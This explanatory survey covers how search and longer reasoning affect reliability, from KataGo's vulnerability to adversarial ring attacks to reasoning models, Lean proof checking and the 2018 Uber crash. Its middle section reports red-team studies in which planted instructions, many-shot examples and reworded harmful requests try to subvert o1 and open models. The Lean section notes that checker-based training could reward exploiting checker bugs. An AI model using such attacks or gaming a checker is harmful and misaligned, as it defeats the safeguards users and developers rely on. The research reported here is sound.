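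The falling success rate resembles Nau's pathology, but there were only 22 puzzles, so each one changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points. KataGo's choices also varied between runs, and Husna and Müller suggest that some of its correct answers were due to chance.

KataGo also played out easier endgames against the exact solver, with 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8 percent of the games in one set and in all of them in another. On single positions from the first set, it had chosen a winning move 98.3 percent of the time with only 100 visits. A small error rate per move can add up when a game requires several correct moves in a row.

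### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, but some pairs must have the same value. If a program gives them different values, at least one of the values is wrong. Fluri and colleagues used this to test Leela with 400 simulations per position. The table shows how often its evaluations of two equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to +1.

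| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

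Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change the game if castling is impossible, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction, so Leela should evaluate both positions equally. Leela did worst on this check, but the researchers had generated the positions at random, and such positions are rare in master games. They also compared several rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to be inconsistent. The other three checks used positions from a database of real games, so their lower failure rates are a better guide to ordinary play.

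More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 simulations, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the decline was close to a straight line. If that trend continued, reducing failures to a hundredth would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Consistency checks miss any error that affects both positions equally. A program that misjudged a fortress would pass if it misjudged the mirrored version by the same amount. The failure rates are therefore a minimum estimate of how often programs misjudge positions.

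Random testing also misses many of the failures that these checks could detect. Fluri and colleagues replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept the ones that made Leela most inconsistent. When Leela used 1,600 simulations, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random testing.

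## How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

A program that plays Go about as well as a beginner can beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo's network misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such a program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), and it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human player. They call its strategy an adversarial policy, meaning one that follows the rules but is designed only to make one particular opponent blunder.

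Stones in Go never move, but a player can capture them. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it is still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo used in these experiments, players get one point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. Dead stones, which human players would agree to remove, stay on the board, and a single one can prevent the empty area around it from counting as the opponent's territory.

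### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any position and read its outputs, but they did not use its parameters. KataGo stayed the same throughout. The adversary's network started with random parameters and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about a fiftieth of the computation per forward pass.

The adversary trained much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. A normal tree search assumes the opponent will choose a good reply, so it rejects any move with a strong refutation. The adversary's search instead took the opponent's replies from KataGo's own policy, so it could find moves that a good player would refute but KataGo would not.

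An adversary that lost every game would learn little about how to win, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. Later they raised this threshold to 75 percent and gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed without capturing those stones. The adversary also passed, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for the territory where the stones remained.

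In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average and put the chance of winning above 99.5 percent, but KataGo lost by about 86 points one move later.

Some people suspected that KataGo passed only because it was following human custom, since a human player might well pass in the same position. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play and that it had trained under the same rules that were used to score its losses.

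This weakness was easy to fix. With only eight visits per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15 percent, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The researchers also added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues next trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, fills its last liberties, and captures it.

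In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary started the inner group on move 20 and began the outer encirclement around move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move until move 189, when the adversary made the capture unavoidable. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of a game like this, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

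The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits, 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58 to 84 percent. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good home hardware, while the adversary used 600 visits.

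Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, but the adversary did not learn to play Go well. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo set up by other people. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. He also beat KataGo and the program Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

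The adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Other people have since used the ring attack by hand against both programs, as well as against FineArt and Sai.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack on a copy of AlphaZero. An agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against a perfect player. Researchers can calculate this exactly for one form of poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, but Go is far too large, so Timbers and colleagues trained an approximate best opponent. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90 percent of games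 against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

A trained attacker can only show that a program is at least this exploitable. If it fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

Researchers have also looked for such weaknesses outside board games. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used an automated search to find situations in a football video game where TiZero, a strong trained player, did much worse than other programs would have. One involved the offside rule.

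### Why ten million visits were not enough

KataGo's search relies on a value network that misjudges the ring. Most moves elsewhere on the board leave the ring intact, so the network makes the same mistake about the positions that follow. Because these errors are strongly correlated, averaging over more positions does little to correct them. The search gets better information only when it reaches the capture or comes close to it.

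To test whether the ring shape causes the error, the researchers changed the colour of one or two stones so that the ring was no longer closed. This barely affected who was winning or what the best move was, but it greatly changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo, which confirmed that the shape was the cause. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could return to where it started, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This is still a hypothesis, although Wang and colleagues found a few parts of one layer that respond very differently to closed and broken rings.

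To see how much search KataGo would need to find a winning move, Pelrine took ten games it had lost using 1,600 visits and picked the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But these games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against weak searches. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo, using a million visits, had lost to the final adversary. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

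The final adversary seems to have learned to set deeper traps. In 25 games that the earlier adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

### Why self-play left the gap

In self-play, a program constantly faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, which might seem to protect it against such attacks. Some idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy.

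In one such idealised form, each player repeatedly adopts the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' average choices then approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. A player that learned only to beat its latest self would instead cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. KataGo's training is more complex than that, but it still does not meet the conditions of the proofs, because it never computes an exact best reply and cannot try every way of playing Go.

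Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A perfect Go player could not be part of such a cycle, because nobody could win more than half the games against it with alternating colours. Some researchers had expected cycles to become rare among strong players too. Elo ratings based only on the adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would place the adversary, which plays at a beginner's level, about 620 points above a superhuman program.

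Large rings are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. Playing against itself probably made this worse, because when both sides rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the game's result rarely exposes the mistake.

More training did not steadily make KataGo less vulnerable. An attack that worked on its final network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier and weaker one. Pelrine's analysis of the games suggests that the weak version did not detect the trap. When it was ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

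### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, down from 100 percent. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training. One of their adversaries exploited a new weakness and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, a superhuman setting. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo would normally capture a stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary can then rescue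 a group that had been dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

A second adversary used a new kind of ring and won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the first attack had stopped working and the second won 3 percent of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, which built a larger ring and won 75 percent.

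Their second defence had nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18 percent of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits. But the final adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

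All nine adversaries used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo had to learn each variant nearly from scratch. The training also made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go, though it remained far above human level.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging groups, which fails on large ones. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

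The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, where the researchers estimate the transformer is slightly stronger than any human. The transformer became more vulnerable to ring attacks as it got stronger during training. Convolution is therefore not the only cause, if it is a cause at all, which makes self-play a more likely explanation. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

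### What more search achieved

The table shows how often an adversary won against the program it had trained to beat, using a ring attack.

| Program attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
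| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

More search helped in every case and stopped some attacks almost completely. The attack in which KataGo gives away two stones became much less effective above 1,024 visits. Another ring attack on the program from the nine rounds won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks suggest why search stops some of them but not others. To avoid giving away the two stones, KataGo has to look only a small, fixed number of moves ahead. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can put the capture too many moves ahead for even a longer search to reach. Pelrine never managed the two-stone attack at 256 visits or more, but he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try with a large ring.

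### Was the contest fair?

The adversary that beat KataGo in 2023 trained on about a million games, and KataGo could not learn from its losses. Few opponents in a real match have the advantage these adversaries had. A human champion who had to play a million games without changing how they played might also turn out to have a habit that an opponent could exploit to win.

The win rates against KataGo don't measure its reliability in ordinary use. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before their study. That record is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, because anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in private, and others can then use any attack that one person discovers. Pelrine did not need to query the network during his games, and he beat programs that the adversary had never trained on.

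The number of practice games also doesn't explain why the mistakes are so elementary. Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an ordinary player takes over from the program at a well-chosen moment, without knowing what happens next. The program fails if that player could reliably avoid the loss. Every program they tested fails, because an amateur would save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it.

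Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program would be harder to exploit if it kept learning while attackers probed it, but they did not test this. Wu's updates to KataGo are a slow version of the same idea, and they did make attacks require more computation. The original adversary reached a 94 percent win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The adversary that won 75 percent of its games against the May 2024 network took about 3,700 days, including the training of the earlier adversaries it built on. But only 293 of those days came after the previous version of the adversary, which is less than 1 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

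The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that same month, so the study's win rates may not apply to current versions.

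## Does longer thinking make a language model more reliable?

Longer thinking usually makes a language model more reliable on problems it can solve in steps, such as mathematics. It helps much less when the model has misread a picture, and it can lower accuracy on easy questions.

A language model runs a forward pass for each token it writes, so a longer chain of reasoning takes more computation. A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, which lets later steps build on earlier ones.

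### Four ways to think longer

Test-time compute can go into one long chain, or into many attempts and some way of choosing among them.

| Method | Is it search? | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| One long chain of reasoning | Only in the text, since nothing outside the model works out the consequences of a step | Slips that the model detects as it continues |
| Many samples and a vote | No, it only counts finished answers | Random slips that differ between samples |
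| Many samples and a learned grader | Partly, since it generates and scores options but does not compute what follows from them | Mistakes the grader detects, even common ones |
| Tree search with an exact checker | Yes | Any invalid step |

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time. In 32 independent samples, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 81 percent. Taking the most common answer would still nearly always give the wrong one. An exact checker would identify the right answer whenever it appeared, while a learned grader would select it only if it scored that answer highest.

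OpenAI reported results for the first three methods when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one chain per problem. Voting among 64 samples raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned grader to choose among 1,000 samples raised it to 93 percent. GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason at length, solved 12 percent.

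### Does reasoning protect against attacks?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack, without training the models to resist these attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. For example, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one.

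One attack gave the model many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a program revised its attack after each failure, up to 25 times. More examples or attempts helped the attacker, but for a fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

Forty people who did not know how much reasoning o1-preview was using tried to make it break its content rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all averaged close to 16 attempts, so the benefit did not grow steadily.

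Longer reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker reworded harmful requests. The attacker usually removed any sign of bad intent, and it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules, because answering the reworded request may not break any rule. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule but can't settle what an ambiguous rule should forbid. The researchers also found a prompt that made the models reason less, which made o1-mini in particular easier to attack.

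A version of o1 that accepts images became more accurate on adversarial images as it reasoned longer. But the attackers had designed those images to fool Google's Bard, so the test doesn't show how o1 would handle images aimed at its own weaknesses.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the text tests on 12 open models. It controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when a model stopped too soon. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of the instructions planted in its input when it reasoned for 100 tokens, and about 75 percent when it reasoned for 16,000. As in OpenAI's study, more reasoning had almost no effect on how models handled harmful requests.

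These gains apply only to the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for the content the attacker wanted, longer chains did worse. One model's score against planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20. If every token has at least a probability *p* of revealing a secret, the probability that a chain of *L* tokens reveals it is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

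If each token of reasoning has an independent one in 10,000 chance of introducing a planted instruction, the chance that one appears at least once is 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. This is dangerous if outsiders can read the reasoning or if the model can use tools before it has finished reasoning. Otherwise, the instruction may do no harm.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data. Models that are already robust would then gain the most. In its tests on images, less robust models benefited only when the attacks were weaker.

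### Easy questions that longer reasoning gets wrong

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. The model kept returning to the irrelevant numbers as it reasoned.

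OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractions but had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes. It did better when the questions also included irrelevant material, apparently because this made the paradox harder to recognise.

A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely fixed this.

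Some of the evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is weaker than it first appears. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues let the models decide how long to reason, took five answers to each question and compared their accuracy by reasoning length. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell sharply as the reasoning got longer. But a model may reason for longer because it is already stuck, in which case the extra length doesn't cause the error. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, the results on the same puzzles were mixed. The fruit question is better evidence because Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both set-ups.

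The researchers also found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning probably does the most harm when the first answer is already right and the extra steps can only replace it. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of simple operations on letters, fits this explanation. It reports that one model, Qwen3.6-27B, did worse at recognising palindromes with its reasoning switched on, while another did equally well either way.

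### Losing sight of the picture

A model that accepts pictures converts each one into tokens, which its attention heads can use as it writes. *Look on Demand* (2026) explains why a long chain of reasoning can weaken the picture's influence. The number of picture tokens stays the same while the text grows, and all the tokens share a fixed total of attention. If every token got an equal share, a 1,000-token picture would get 83 percent of the attention when followed by a 200-token question, and 19 percent after another 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Real models don't divide attention equally, so the effect has to be measured.

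In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight small reasoning models with the models they were built from, which answered without long reasoning. On five tests of visual perception, all eight reasoning models described things not in the picture more often than the originals did. They also gave less attention to the picture.

This comparison can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of the extra training, so Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning within the same model. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy on questions about pictures generally rose and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths for perception than for mathematics. Removing the reasoning altogether also lowered accuracy.

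In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), Tian, Zou and colleagues stopped three models at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy peaked partway through the reasoning, then fell more than 2 percentage points by the end, cancelling most of the earlier gain. In one model, 55 percent of the errors came from misreading the picture and 33 percent from faulty logic.

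Showing the picture again at intervals improved accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Most of the errors remained, which suggests that forgetting the picture is only part of the problem, although Tian and colleagues conclude that it is the fundamental one.

Later tests gave mixed results on whether reasoning helps with pictures, and the effect seems to depend on the task. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), reasoning improved every model at all three levels of difficulty, and without it the open models did little better than chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reasoning helped 12 open models with some spatial tasks but lowered their average accuracy at estimating volume from 29.2 to 20.2 percent. In *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026), reasoning raised one model's accuracy at counting the crossings in drawings of knots from 9 to 14 percent,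 and another's from 8 to 11 percent. Both models could count eight crossings almost perfectly but were guessing when there were 20.

Longer reasoning may also make audio models less reliable. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that it made one model's accuracy fall sharply. Training that rewarded good reasoning fixed this, and the best results came from reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

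### Can a model look again?

Some models can crop a picture and zoom in while they reason, a method that OpenAI's o3 popularised. Unlike writing more text about the same picture, zooming has the network process the enlarged region in a new forward pass, which can reveal small print that was too blurred in the first version.

The benefit may be smaller than it appears. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites studies in which models improved after training with tools that enlarge pictures, but the gains came mostly from general improvement during training and less from the enlarged pictures. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that misread a picture, generated new visual tokens to examine it again, and kept its original mistake.

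Some tasks are almost impossible without looking repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 problems of this kind. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, taking about half a minute per problem. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.5, solved 2.4 percent with no reasoning and 10.6 percent with its longest reasoning, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per problem. It also scored 2.4 percent without the picture.

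Systems that could write and run their own image-processing code did better. The best, which used Claude Fable 5, solved 50.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 3.5 percent for the same model without tools. The code worked well for comparing shapes, which it could cut out and measure. It often failed on realistic textures, for example by treating a shadowed hedge as an open path, and the model did not detect the error in the resulting picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools shift the difficulty from perceiving the image to checking the code's output.

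Newer models still make simple visual mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., November 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6-Astra did best, answering 65.6 percent of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts. No model exceeded 27.5 percent on counting. These scores understate how well models handle everyday pictures, because the researchers had removed questions that models found too easy. But allowing three attempts makes the models look more reliable than they would with one.

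### When a learned grader guides the search

A learned grader can score both unfinished and finished solutions, so a program can drop bad attempts early. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this on two sets of mathematics problems in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step, a small language model wrote several possible continuations, a grader scored them, and the program extended only the best. For comparison, the model also wrote complete solutions without a grader. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

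When each method produced one finished solution, guided search often scored far higher than unguided sampling, by more than 20 percentage points in one test on school problems. Its lead disappeared as the number of solutions grew. On the harder problems, search guided by one type of grader fell behind unguided sampling at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

With that type of grader, 77 to 89 percent of failures happened because the grader had discarded every promising partial solution at some step. A larger pool of candidates contains more right answers, but also more wrong ones that a grader may overrate, which is a risk whenever a program picks the highest score. The gap at 32 solutions grew from 24 to 33 points when the training data lacked the hardest problems.

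The comparison is biased towards unguided sampling, because someone still has to find the one right answer among 32, which requires a vote or another grader if there is no checker. The comparison still suggests that discarding unfinished solutions is riskier than ranking finished ones. OpenAI's o1 result is consistent with this, since its grader chose among complete solutions and still helped when there were 1,000 to choose from. But the models in the two studies were very different, so this is only a plausible explanation.

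### AlphaProof and exact checking

Lean, a language for formal mathematics, can check a program's proofs without a learned grader. A mathematician or a program writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check is a routine calculation, even if the proof took days to find.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's combination of a network and tree search to proofs. The proof assistant Lean replaces the rules of Go. It rejects invalid steps and works out what remains to be proved after each valid one. The network can still waste time by misjudging which steps are promising, but it can't make an invalid proof pass.

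AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal ones. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because Lean can check a proof of the resulting formal statement. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof also generates variants and trains on them before it answers. Unlike the four methods in the table, this changes the network's parameters.

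At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems, a result Nature Asia (2025) equates with a silver medal. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that people first translated the problems into Lean by hand and that some solutions took up to three days.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students. In September 2026, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that OpenAI certified the proof in Lean. The week before, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Anthropic had completed a Lean version of Fermat's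 Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean itself can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof, which an AI system had helped to produce, exploited an error in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the error within an hour of receiving a formal report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the error could have let Lean accept any theorem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a separate flaw, outside the kernel, that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct.

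An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. But training that rewards a system when a checker accepts its proofs could also reward it for finding bugs, much as training against KataGo rewarded an adversary for finding KataGo's blind spots. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes bugs harder to exploit, though Kumar showed that one file could exploit different bugs in two checkers.

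A more common danger is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Somebody who forgets this could state a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. A statement can also include contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows. The kernel will accept a valid proof in either case. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity warns that, with AI-written proofs, people who don't know Lean cannot tell what they have formalised.

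A correct statement can also prove less than readers assume. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean version. A mathematician who examined it, quoted on skybrian-links, found that it proved only that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory. Lean had not checked the theorem itself, which was assumed.

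People therefore still have to read the statements and the list of assumptions, but that is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release with 249 pages of mathematics, where checking the translation into Lean means examining twelve statements.

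## What goes wrong when recognition feeds planning in one machine?

A driverless car's planner works from a description of the street that other software has prepared, so mistakes in the description carry over into the plan. The car can then choose a manoeuvre that suits the described street but not the real one. No program can check the description against the real street, whereas AlphaProof can rely on Lean to reject an invalid step.

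Most driverless cars recognize and plan in stages. For example, when a cyclist is ahead, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) first record the scene. Detection software finds an object in the recordings, and classification software labels it a cyclist. Tracking links successive sightings to work out the cyclist's speed and direction, and prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. The planner then compares possible paths for the car, and the control software turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Detection and classification are recognition, planning is a form of search, and prediction supplies the model that the search needs.

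Information can get lost between recognition and planning. If the classifier gives "cyclist" a probability of 55 percent and passes on only that label, the planner can't tell this case from one where the probability was 99 percent. Comparing more paths doesn't help, because the planner treats the object as a cyclist in all of them. KataGo's search had a similar problem when its network misjudged a ring of stones in every position along a branch.

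### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

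| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
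| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A simple prediction extends an object's past movement. If the object was at position *x*<sub>1</sub> and then, Δ seconds later, at *x*<sub>2</sub>, its position after another τ seconds should be about

*x*<sub>2</sub> + τ (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) / Δ.

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so it could not use them to project the object's path. It instead assumed a typical goal for the new label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

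At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner planned a path to the right of an object it treated as stationary. This would have been sensible for a stationary object, but the woman was walking from left to right.

The software limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 44.6 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It had about 160 feet left when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment could still have prevented the collision.

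By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

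The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

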